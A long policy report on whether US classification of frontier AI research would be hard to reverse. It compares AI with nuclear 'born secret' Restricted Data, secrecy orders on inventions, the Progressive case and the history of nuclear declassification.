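# Why classification of AI research would be hard to reverse

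## What classification does and who controls a classified technology

Classification is an official decision, or a rule of law, that makes information secret and its unauthorized disclosure punishable. Governments use it for war plans, the identities of spies, codes and the design of nuclear weapons. Declassification officially removes these restrictions but does not by itself publish the information, so a declassified paper can sit in an archive for years before anyone outside government reads it.

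The United States has two classification systems. Officials acting under a presidential order decide case by case what to classify as national security information. The Atomic Energy Act automatically makes information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret until officials release it.

Both systems predate the AI models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now build. If the government brought frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) under either system, officials would decide who may see, do and publish the work, and who may buy the company that holds it. This report examines whether they would keep those powers permanently, even after the state had sold any shares it held. It considers shares because public ownership is under discussion. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*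 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets three levels of secrecy for national security information, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak. Leaking Confidential information could damage national security, leaking Secret information could damage it seriously, and leaking Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave damage". The official who picks the level must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is serious doubt about whether the information needs to be secret, the official must not classify it, and if there is serious doubt about the level, the official must pick the lower one.

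To see a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, which is an official finding that the government may trust them with such information. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular information. Even a Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret document. For the most sensitive material, officials add compartments, which are open only to named people who need the information in them. The formal version of a compartment under the order is the special access program. Only a few very senior officials can create one, ordinarily after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules will not protect it. They must review each program every year.

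Civilian scientists did much to bring compartmentalisation, the practice of giving each researcher only the classified information his task requires, into American research. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces it to the National Defense Research Council, a group of scientific administrators who began advising the armed services on weapons in 1940. The council adopted the practice largely to persuade sceptical officers that academics could keep secrets. Its secretary later judged that such rigid rules had been unnecessary, though they had probably made the services more willing to share. The Army then applied compartmentalisation very strictly in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, where it delayed the work at least once. Quist observes that so many leading scientists had worked under these conditions by 1945 that peacetime controls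 seemed less strange to them than they would have before the war.

### How one decision spreads

Original classification is the first decision to make a piece of information secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority can make that decision. Derivative classification requires no such authority. It means marking a new document as classified because it contains or restates information that is already classified. Anyone who quotes or summarizes a classified source has to copy its markings onto the new document.

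Suppose that in 2026 an official classifies as Secret, until 2036, the fact that a certain AI model can break into a certain naval radio. An analyst repeats the fact in a budget memo and marks the memo Secret until 2036. An engineer at a contractor then copies the fact into a design report, along with material from another source that is classified until 2050. Under the order, the engineer must apply the longest period among the sources, so the report stays classified until 2050. That is fourteen years longer than the official chose for the fact, and the official may never see the report.

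### Secrecy by decision and secrecy by statute

An original classification under the order must meet four conditions. An official with the right authority must make it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, among them weapons systems, cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must expect damage from disclosure. And the government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The last condition matters most to an AI company, because a model that it trains with its own money, for its own customers, lies outside the order until a contract or another arrangement gives the government control of the information. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

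Classification also has time limits. If the official classifying information cannot name an earlier date or event for its release, they set the release for ten years later, or up to twenty-five if the information is sensitive enough. No information may stay classified indefinitely, although the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified beyond the ordinary limit.

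Nuclear information that fits the statutory definition is Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it. Lawyers and officials call it "born secret" or "born classified". Quist explains that the government cannot put information into this category, only remove it. The rule applies no matter who did the work, so a private citizen without a clearance could write down Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI "Born Secret"?* that even an undergraduate's independent discovery would be secret under this doctrine. They also suggest that it might cover openly released AI models if they contained nuclear information that the public could retrieve.

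In practice, the Energy Department applies the doctrine more mildly. Since 1998 its rules have required the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally, in writing, before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. But its approach to release still differs from that of the ordinary classification system. In the preamble to its revised rule, the Department of Energy (2018) wrote that Restricted Data is never automatically declassified, because of its sensitivity. The department also renamed the people who mark nuclear documents "derivative classifiers", to show that they make no original decisions.

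A national security secret therefore moves closer to its release date even if officials do nothing, whereas Restricted Data stays secret unless they act.

### What a state could classify in an AI company

AI companies already keep some of their work secret. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) described an OpenAI model that was good enough at mathematics for a gold medal in the leading international competition, and that the company planned to hold back for months. The article argued that such gaps between internal and public systems were growing. A company can end this secrecy whenever it likes, but once the state has classified the same material, only officials can declassify it.

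Five kinds of material are candidates: model weights, training methods, training data, test results and security arrangements.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can store them as a file on a few guarded servers. The file is large, but anyone who copies it has a working model and needs only the machines to run it. The file loses value as better models appear.

Training methods are harder to keep secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how a company might protect them, drawing on a workshop with twenty specialists in AI and security. Some methods run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences that a thief could pick up from an overheard phone call or a glance at a screen. The researchers found little relation between a method's importance and the difficulty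 of stealing it. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based, can be explained in conversation. Outsiders can also infer some methods from a finished product's behaviour. Because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, the researchers' plan centres on dividing it into compartments. At its two highest levels of protection, they expect isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which a company might not manage without government help.

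Methods also lose their special value when a better technique replaces them or another laboratory discovers them independently. This can happen within weeks or take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace held for ten years, the default classification period under the 2009 order, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 33,000. That extrapolation is too long to rely on, but many methods would probably stop being useful before a ten-year classification ended. Under derivative classification, however, a new method takes on the old marking if its description restates part of a secret one, so a field could stay closed even as each secret in it became obsolete.

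Raw training data are bulky, and much of the text in them is public. The valuable part is often how the data were chosen and cleaned, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count among the methods and which can spread as easily as the other methods. A test result may be a single sentence about what a model can do. It is of little interest once the next model arrives, unless it exposes a flaw in a real system, which makes it dangerous until someone repairs the flaw. Records of security arrangements, such as network plans and lists of who holds which keys, can be copied like any other document and become outdated when the company changes the arrangements.

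Official secrecy has begun with test results. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing for new models, and developers take part in the process voluntarily. Later that month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for testing methods "at appropriate classification levels" and for its own classified annex.

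### Owning a company and controlling its work

State control, in the sense that matters here, is the power to settle four things, whether or not the state owns shares.

- Who may see the work. Officials grant or refuse clearances, and a company cannot overrule them, even on behalf of its own directors.
- Who may do it. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges. Quist records that they complied. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported a similar request to AI companies over work that might help break encryption, an account that the National Security Agency disputes, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.
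- Who may publish it. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies that it had already printed.
- Who may buy the company. A firm needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it may hold or work on classified information. Officials apply a test of foreign ownership, control or influence, and a buyer who would make the firm fail it puts the firm's secret business at risk.

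The Commission did not need to own shares in the magazine or the centrifuge companies to get its way. Contracts can give a government similar power. The June 2026 memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which the armed forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives the government, as a customer, a veto over such changes. An investor with 5 percent of the same company could vote at the annual meeting and collect any dividends, but the stake would not by itself settle any of the four questions, and selling it would not change the government's answers to them.

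### What it would mean to reverse classification

Reversing classification can mean that officials remove the label, that outsiders become able to use the knowledge, or that the state loses its veto over the work. Any of these can happen without the others.

Under the 2009 order, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so what has become widely known can still be classified. Declassification, in turn, may help outsiders very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without computing power, data and skilled engineers, and the same is true for someone who reads it lawfully after its release.

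A government can keep its veto over classified knowledge even when outsiders use that knowledge. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 so that private industry could build power reactors, and in April 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data in civil business. The government still chose which companies could do so. Much nuclear information later became public, but Congress had barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, and the Commission kept legal control over whatever it had not released.

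The weak claim about AI is that reversal would be slow. Labels, practical barriers and official vetoes would outlast the reasons for them, perhaps by decades, but would eventually be removed. The strong claim is that state control would become permanent. The government might declassify much of the research and sell every share it owned, but it would still decide who could see, do, publish and buy the most important work. Long delays in releasing old secrets support the weak claim but cannot establish the strong one, because the strong claim concerns the state's veto rather than how long secrets are kept. One example of a state losing such a veto over a technology would show that permanence is not automatic, but not whether AI is more like that technology or more like nuclear weapons.

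## Laws that make private research secret, and whether they reach AI

The executive order that governs ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, controls or has paid for, so most of what an AI company does with its own money falls outside it. Two American statutes also cover private research. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret no matter who produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets officials order a private inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret. A law that classified AI research would probably borrow from one or both, and firms' experience under those statutes gives some idea of how it would work.

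### How information becomes Restricted Data

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The original draft, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have restricted technical information related to basic nuclear science but not the science itself. Congress could not find a workable line between the two. One witness told the senators that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Congress also worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic secrets, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada in early 1946 added to that worry. According to Quist, the final law controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

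Its definition of Restricted Data had three branches, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept with small changes. In the 1954 wording the term takes in all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The word "design" was added to the definition in 1954. The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category, and everything else within the three branches is secret.

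No official has to weigh the harm of disclosure before information becomes secret, because Congress already made that judgement for the whole subject. Officials may still have to work out whether a particular document fits the statute's definition, but they do not decide whether secrecy is worthwhile. The rule rested on the assumption that a new nuclear discovery might matter so much that control could not wait for anyone's decision.

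Events in 1940 lend that assumption some support. Without any government order, American physicists withheld a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

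The born-secret rule was also easy to accept because it took little away from private owners. For years after the war, almost all American nuclear information originated in government facilities, and the government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country. Makers of conventional weapons, by contrast, often developed ideas themselves and then tried to sell them to the armed services, so the government had to act to classify their work. AI companies have developed their models in much the same way, and a born-secret law for AI would apply from its first day to an existing private industry.

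The nuclear law can apply to private inventors. If a chemist used her own money to develop a new way of separating uranium isotopes with lasers, her data would fall under the law's second branch, because enriching uranium produces special nuclear material. But under notices that the Atomic Energy Commission issued in 1967 and 1972, research on new separation methods could remain unclassified until it showed a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of material. This exception did not cover gas centrifuges and gaseous diffusion, which were already known to work.

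Once the chemist has demonstrated her process, she must notify the government, which tells her how to handle the information. Under the 1998 rule, the energy secretary or the deputy secretary must then decide personally whether it is Restricted Data. If it is, she may discuss her own invention only with people officials have authorized. Zhang and Henderson explain that the Act provides fines and imprisonment for anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

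### Private firms under the nuclear rules

The four companies that gave up private centrifuge research in the 1960s already held Commission permits to see Restricted Data. They could hardly have continued without the Commission's goodwill, and a request was enough to stop them. Centrifuge development continued as a government programme until 1985, when the Energy Department cancelled the enrichment plant it was building.

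KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, tried to produce energy by crushing small pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers, a process that shares some physics with a hydrogen bomb. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Energy Department's classification office, told Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, that officials considered some of the company's technology classified in the early 1970s. This did not stop the company's experiments, and in 1974 it reported neutrons from fusion in a laser-compressed pellet. It later depended on federal contracts to make fuel pellets for other laboratories, and it closed after losing that work in the early 1990s.

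The best documented case is SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), which the Australian company Silex Systems developed. On 26 June 2001 the energy secretary determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. Quist records this as the first such decision under the 1998 rule. Silex Systems survived as a listed company, and its American licensee, Global Laser Enrichment, has continued to develop the process under US security controls.

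Secrecy News at first described SILEX as unique, then corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the classification office, remembered at least one earlier case in which the government had classified private information. It involved a technology like AVLIS (atomic vapour laser isotope separation), which uses lasers to pick out one isotope from uranium vapour. The newsletter did not name the firm or give the date. Weston-Dawkes also said that officials had long approached private researchers whose work might need a classification review.

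These firms worked in a narrow field where the state controlled the materials, the permits and much of the demand. They had few alternatives to working with the state, so a quiet request from an official was hard to refuse. AI companies sell to the public and raise money from private investors, so they can refuse more easily. They would lose some of that independence if government contracts became a large part of their business.

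### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventions in any field of technology, even if the government neither owned nor funded any part of the work. In 1917, Congress had first given the patent commissioner power to keep some private inventions secret. Under the 1951 law, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An inventor who discloses it anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. The inventor can appeal the order to the commerce secretary and claim compensation.

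In peacetime a secrecy order lasts at most a year, but the agency can renew it each time it finds that the national interest requires it. According to Patent Office figures, 5,135 orders were in force in 2010 and a little over 6,000 in 2022, counting both government-funded and private inventions. Despite the one-year limit, officials have added orders faster than they have dropped them.

The Act does not exclude AI. If a company applied to patent a training method that made models much better at breaking codes, the Patent Office could impose a secrecy order on it. But the office can act only when someone files an application, and AI companies already keep much of their most valuable research as trade secrets. Officials could therefore use the Act to restrict particular AI inventions, but not to make the whole field secret.

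### *United States v. The Progressive*

According to Quist, the government has only once gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland prepared an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked from publicly available information. The government accepted that much of the science was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and that the article was therefore Restricted Data.

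Judge Robert Warren, of the federal district court in Wisconsin, was uneasy about stopping a magazine from publishing, but he granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson point out that, when considering intent, he did not closely examine what the magazine's editors had believed. Once he was satisfied that the information could injure the country, he largely assumed that they had reason to believe it would.

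The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing essentially the same information, and the government dropped its suit. *The Progressive* then published the article.

The case did not settle whether Congress may make a private citizen's own ideas secret from the moment the citizen has them. A preliminary injunction is temporary, one district judge's reasoning does not bind other courts, and no higher court decided the question. The facts were also a poor test of it because, as Secrecy News points out, the dispute concerned information that the government had already produced and classified. A new method of enriching uranium, or of training an AI model, would raise the harder question of whether the law can make secret an idea that the government never had.

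### Whether Congress would have to act

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat a law that classified AI research. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Because Mark and Scher consider research classification a sound policy, their account of its legal weaknesses carries more weight than the same account would from an AI company.

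Mark and Scher argue first that federal agencies lack the necessary power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. A general statute about security or trade would probably not be clear enough to support control over a whole field of research, so Congress would have to pass a new one. They allow that emergency legislation might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. For a permanent scheme, they cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, because in it Congress gave an agency control over research in a named field.

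A new statute would then have to survive a First Amendment challenge. An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume such orders unconstitutional. Mark and Scher call the classification of research a "classic prior restraint". To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Academic research has strong protection. Commercial research probably has some too, though a court might treat it as a less protected kind of speech.

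That test is much easier to meet for some AI secrets than for others. Suppose a researcher wants to publish a more efficient way to train models. A reader would have to train a model and then misuse it to do any harm, so a judge could reasonably doubt that the threat was direct or immediate. A paper that explained how to make an existing public model attack power stations would be much easier to suppress.

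Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. United States*, a case about publishing encryption software, and read the appeals court as distinguishing code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. If they are right, the government would face less constitutional difficulty in requiring approval before a company releases a model's weights than in stopping a scientist from publishing an idea. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept such a licensing scheme if Congress authorizes it. They worry more that agencies will make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

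The constitutional objection protects people who want to publish, but it gives much less protection to a company that accepts a classified contract or to employees who sign the accompanying agreements. A government that expected to lose in court would have good reason to impose secrecy by contract instead.

The US government has also found more power in existing law than Mark and Scher's argument might suggest. On 12 June 2026 it made Anthropic close access to two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A Russian report that drew on the news agency AFP, *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка* (Antipov, 2026), described this as the first time Washington had used export controls to take a frontier model out of service. Officials later let a limited group of American partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. OpenAI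 agreed to let the government check customers one by one before they could use GPT-5.6.

None of this made research secret, and the order against Anthropic lasted only weeks. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, also writes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. Still, without a new law from Congress, the government decided who could use a privately developed model.

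The arrangements that followed are hard to challenge because outsiders cannot read them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

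### Whether the Atomic Energy Act already covers AI models

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 may already cover one kind of information that AI models could produce. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which produced instructions for a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them entirely from public sources. They base this on the *Progressive* case, where the government objected to the combination of facts that were separately available. Language models are good at combining facts in this way.

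Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models that a company runs on its own servers and models that anyone can download. A company can filter the answers of a model on its servers, so perhaps only the forbidden answers would be Restricted Data. Filters on a downloadable model are easy to remove. If its weights held retrievable nuclear information, they might be secret from the moment that training put the information there. Zhang and Henderson leave open whether this would apply to the whole file or only to the part containing the nuclear information. Nobody can reliably remove one subject from a set of weights and leave the rest intact, so a rule about bomb designs could end up restricting who may hold the whole model.

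The energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs. A developer's own warnings might also count against it. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that frontier models could pose real nuclear risks, and a court that followed Judge Warren might treat such statements as proof that the company had reason to expect harm. That would penalize the companies that test for the danger and report what they find.

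The argument rests on one non-binding ruling, and the 1998 rule on personal approval would still apply. The Atomic Energy Act also covers only weapons design, nuclear material and nuclear energy, so it does not reach a method for training a model to write software, however powerful the model turns out to be. The Act might give the government authority over certain models, but Mark and Scher's conclusion still holds for AI research in general, which the Act does not cover.

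### Official comparisons with nuclear weapons

Several American officials have compared AI with the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a critique of the comparison, cites two examples. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both used the comparison to describe a national effort to win a race, not to propose classifying research.

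The most widely reported remark of 2026, by CIA director John Ratcliffe, was no more specific. He told a conference in Washington that it would not be misplaced to describe the capabilities of such models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Antipov's report had a headline that neural networks had been equated with the atomic bomb, and a summary that referred to a radical way to subordinate civilian developers. But the AFP report it was based on, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026), presents Ratcliffe's words as a comparison of capabilities.

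The ATOMIC Act, a bill in Congress proposed by Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, comes closer to the nuclear secrecy rules. Energy Department laboratories would test the largest developers' models for nuclear risks before public release. The bill would apply to companies that had invested $2 billion in AI over five years or had used very large amounts of computing to train a model. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), a Deseret News article, the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes the generation of Restricted Data. The sponsors thus assume, as Zhang and Henderson do, that a model can produce Restricted Data. But the bill provides for testing and the protection of companies' trade secrets, and would not make their research secret.

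*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, also takes nuclear regulation as its model. It would sort AI systems into hazard levels, which would be public, and place federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. It borrows from US controls on nuclear materials but not from those on nuclear ideas. These official statements and proposals point towards inspection and licensing, which a government can carry out without declaring any AI research born secret.

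### Undoing a statute and undoing an order

A president can revoke an executive order on classification at any time without asking Congress. Revocation can end the authority to classify new information, but someone still has to release what is already classified. Presidents have usually replaced such orders rather than ending the classification system. Barack Obama's 2009 order replaced Bill Clinton's 1995 order, and documents classified under the older order did not become public when it lapsed.

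A statute is harder to remove. Both houses of Congress must vote to repeal it, and the president must sign the repeal unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. The closest test of this in the nuclear field was the 1954 Act. Conditions for loosening control were unusually good, because industry, President Dwight Eisenhower and Congress all favoured wider civilian use of nuclear technology. Congress made declassification easier but kept the rule that nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created, which is still law more than seventy years later.

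Some of the nuclear system's limits on secrecy are easier to change than the secrecy power itself. The 1998 rule on personal approval is a departmental regulation, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. If Congress copied the nuclear model for AI, the power to make private research secret would be in statute, but some limits on its use might be in rules that officials could rewrite.

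Courts could strike down a born-secret law for AI research even if Congress refused to repeal it, and Mark and Scher's analysis suggests that such a law would be vulnerable. But a court can rule only if someone brings a case and the case lasts long enough to be decided. When the government abandoned its suit against *The Progressive*, the magazine was free to publish, but the born-secret rule remained in force.

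## How nuclear secrets are released, and how releases have been undone

Nuclear secrets have no release date, so since 1946 American officials have had to decide which to make public. They released a great deal in the 1950s and again in the 1990s. Since the late 1990s they have also taken back some information that was already public.

### From proposal to release

In June 2006, the Department of Energy decided to release the name of an oil used to lubricate an American gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The decision appears in *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, the Federation of American Scientists' list of memoranda obtained through records requests.

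Under the rule the Department of Energy adopted in 2018, anyone may propose that it declassify Restricted Data, even without a security clearance. The proposal goes to the department's associate under secretary for environment, health, safety and security. It should describe the information as well as the proposer can, and it may include a reason. The department must also look for candidates itself. At least once every five years, it reviews its classification guides, the written instructions staff use to determine which facts are secret.

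Officials begin with a list of presumptions. Basic science and civilian power reactors are presumed open. Detailed bomb designs are presumed secret, even for retired weapons, and so are the critical components of machines that make nuclear material, which is bad news for the historian. Officials then weigh seven considerations. They ask whether the information would:

- cast doubt on the whole system if it stayed secret, because experts already know it;
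- help someone defeat or endanger an American weapon;
- help another country build nuclear weapons;
- help terrorists do so;
- harm foreign relations;
- benefit public debate or the economy;
- save a government programme money or make it more acceptable to the public.

The associate under secretary then decides whether the department can publish the information "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The rule sets no deadline for answering a proposal. If officials have significant doubt about whether newly created information needs to be secret, they must not classify it, but the rule has no such provision for information that is already secret.

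When the Department of Energy declassifies a fact, it changes its guides, but historians still have no document to read. The department's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) explains that the fact becomes eligible for release wherever it occurs, but a document containing it can't be released until reviewers have deleted every other secret in it. For example, a report that names an oil whose use is no longer secret may also give the speed of the rotor, which still is. One decision can therefore release thousands of pages or hardly any.

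If the Department of Energy refuses a historian's request, the historian has little recourse outside the department. An interagency panel hears appeals about ordinary secrets, but officials must remove the nuclear portions of a document before it goes to the panel. The associate under secretary, who decides on declassification proposals, also makes the final decision on appeals over Restricted Data. A 2018 rule ended reviews on request for weapon blueprints and engineering documents, on the grounds that the reviews took great effort and released little. The department once had an advisory panel on openness, but the secretary abolished its parent board in 2006, and the panel did not return when the department revived the board in 2010.

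The procedure for declassifying nuclear information could expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed end dates for certain regulations unless the department extended them, and a companion rule from the department listed the declassification procedure among them. The procedure was still in force on 9 July 2026, according to *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If it lapsed, the Atomic Energy Act would still make nuclear information secret, but a historian would lose the written procedure for proposing a release, and the requirement of personal approval for classifying private work would also end.

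### Why some secrets need two departments

Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed this category so that the armed forces could handle information about the weapons they carried under roughly the same rules as their other secrets. The Energy and Defense Departments move information into the category once both agree that the information mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and that ordinary protection is enough. Typical examples are how many weapons exist and where the armed forces have kept them.

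The two departments must also agree before such information becomes public. The Energy Department knows what a figure might reveal about a weapon's design, and the Pentagon knows what it might reveal about war plans. But if they disagree, the information stays secret, because this category has no automatic declassification, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in one of its petitions. That happened in 2019, when the federation asked for the current number of American warheads. According to UPI (2019), the Energy Department had no objection to releasing it, but the Pentagon refused.

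### The first releases

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves asked the physicist Richard Tolman to work out what the Manhattan Project could make public. Universities and companies were pressing for access to its results. Tolman's committee drew up a declassification guide, which Groves issued as policy in March 1946, about five months before the Atomic Energy Act became law.

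The early releases mostly covered chemistry, metallurgy and physics. American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington in November 1947 to revise the declassification guide, and published a new version the following March. The three countries had shared secrets during the war, so any of them could have exposed the others' information by publishing its own.

Scientists who learned that a nuclear subject had been declassified could publish on it and discuss it at meetings. Apart from that, according to the Department of Energy's history of these decisions, news of a release mostly reached only the classification officers who needed it for their work. The department did not compile a full list of the decisions until 1994, and had to search the files of three successive agencies to do so. Most of the documents that recorded the decisions were still classified because of other information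 in them.

### The release of reactor knowledge

The best evidence that a government can reverse nuclear secrecy comes from the 1950s. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, and almost everything about the atomic programme was secret through the 1940s. In August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, American scientists presented reactor designs and operating results to delegates from dozens of countries, including the Soviet Union. The American delegation also brought a working research reactor.

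President Eisenhower had publicly committed to sharing in December 1953, when he told the United Nations that the atom should serve peaceful purposes. He could hardly offer other countries help with nuclear power while keeping the basic engineering secret. The United States also wanted those countries to buy American rather than Soviet or British equipment. The Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954, and Britain was building a much larger station.

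Industry also needed the information. An electricity company could not easily order, insure or staff a power station whose workings were secret, and universities could not train engineers for it. Only selected companies had permits to use Restricted Data, and this arrangement was a poor basis for an industry that hoped to sell reactors around the world.

By the time the United States released its reactor knowledge, several other countries had built their own reactors, so secrecy protected less than it had in 1945. That alone probably would not have led to the release. The United States still keeps the detailed designs of its early bombs secret, even though the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Powerful people wanted reactor knowledge published and stood to gain from it, whereas no comparable group was asking for bomb designs.

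Officials could also separate much, but not all, of reactor engineering from weapons. Papers at Geneva described how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is also necessary for making plutonium bombs. The government accepted that risk but kept uranium enrichment and submarine reactors secret.

Research on controlled fusion opened up even faster. In 1955 the public knew only that the American programme existed and where the work took place. By 1959 the Commission had declassified all of the research. Fusion power had turned out to be very difficult, and the magnetic machines that physicists were building had little military use. Soviet scientists had also begun to discuss their work openly.

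These releases have lasted. Seventy years later, civilian power reactors and magnetic fusion are both on the department's current list of subjects presumed open. This is strong evidence that secrecy need not be permanent, even after Congress has written it into law. AI companies already have the paying customers that reactor builders hoped for in 1954, so commercial pressure to publish or sell classified AI work could be strong from the beginning.

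But the state kept much of its control even as it released information. Companies still needed a government licence to build and run a reactor. The legal definition of Restricted Data has always included nuclear energy. Under the department's rule, its classification director can classify new information in a subject that officials have already declassified, unless that information is already widespread in published literature. Reactor engineers have worked in the open since the 1950s partly because officials have chosen not to use this power more often.

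### The slow decades and the 1993 openness programme

Nothing on the scale of the 1950s release happened again for more than thirty years. Officials continued to declassify individual facts, sometimes long after outsiders had worked them out. The basic principle of the hydrogen bomb is that radiation from an atomic explosion compresses and ignites a separate store of fusion fuel. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, but the Energy Department acknowledged this principle only in 1979, the year of the *Progressive* case.

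The end of the Cold War changed this. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, began an openness programme by disclosing more than 200 previously unannounced nuclear tests and figures for the government's plutonium. Her department began to publish its declassification decisions, then reviewed its whole classification policy. The review's 1997 report led to another large batch of releases.

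In January 2001 the department wrote that it had made far fewer declassifications since the review and expected this to continue. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*, officials marked the next edition of the department's list of declassified information as "Official Use Only" and released it only after a records request.

The federation's later collection of memoranda gives a rough idea of the pace since then. It contains about sixty decisions from January 2004 to August 2020, or fewer than four a year, but it is only a selection, so the true number is higher. Most of the decisions released very narrow facts, such as the thickness of the nickel plating on one component. Eight concern the size of the warhead stockpile. In one entry from April 2018, the department deleted the name of the subject it had declassified.

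### Kyl-Lott and the search of the archives

In 1995, President Clinton ordered agencies to release most classified records automatically once they were twenty-five years old. As agencies began declassifying old files in bulk, the Energy Department worried that other agencies' reviewers had missed nuclear information in some of the files.

Congress responded in October 1998 with a law that barred agencies from declassifying a record until someone had checked it page by page for nuclear information. Agencies could skip the check only for records "highly unlikely" to contain any, and only after the department had sent Congress a plan for identifying those records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1998) reproduces the law and the legislators' explanation, in which they wrote that they did not intend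 to slow the release of old files. But the law stopped bulk declassification until sixty days after Congress received the plan.

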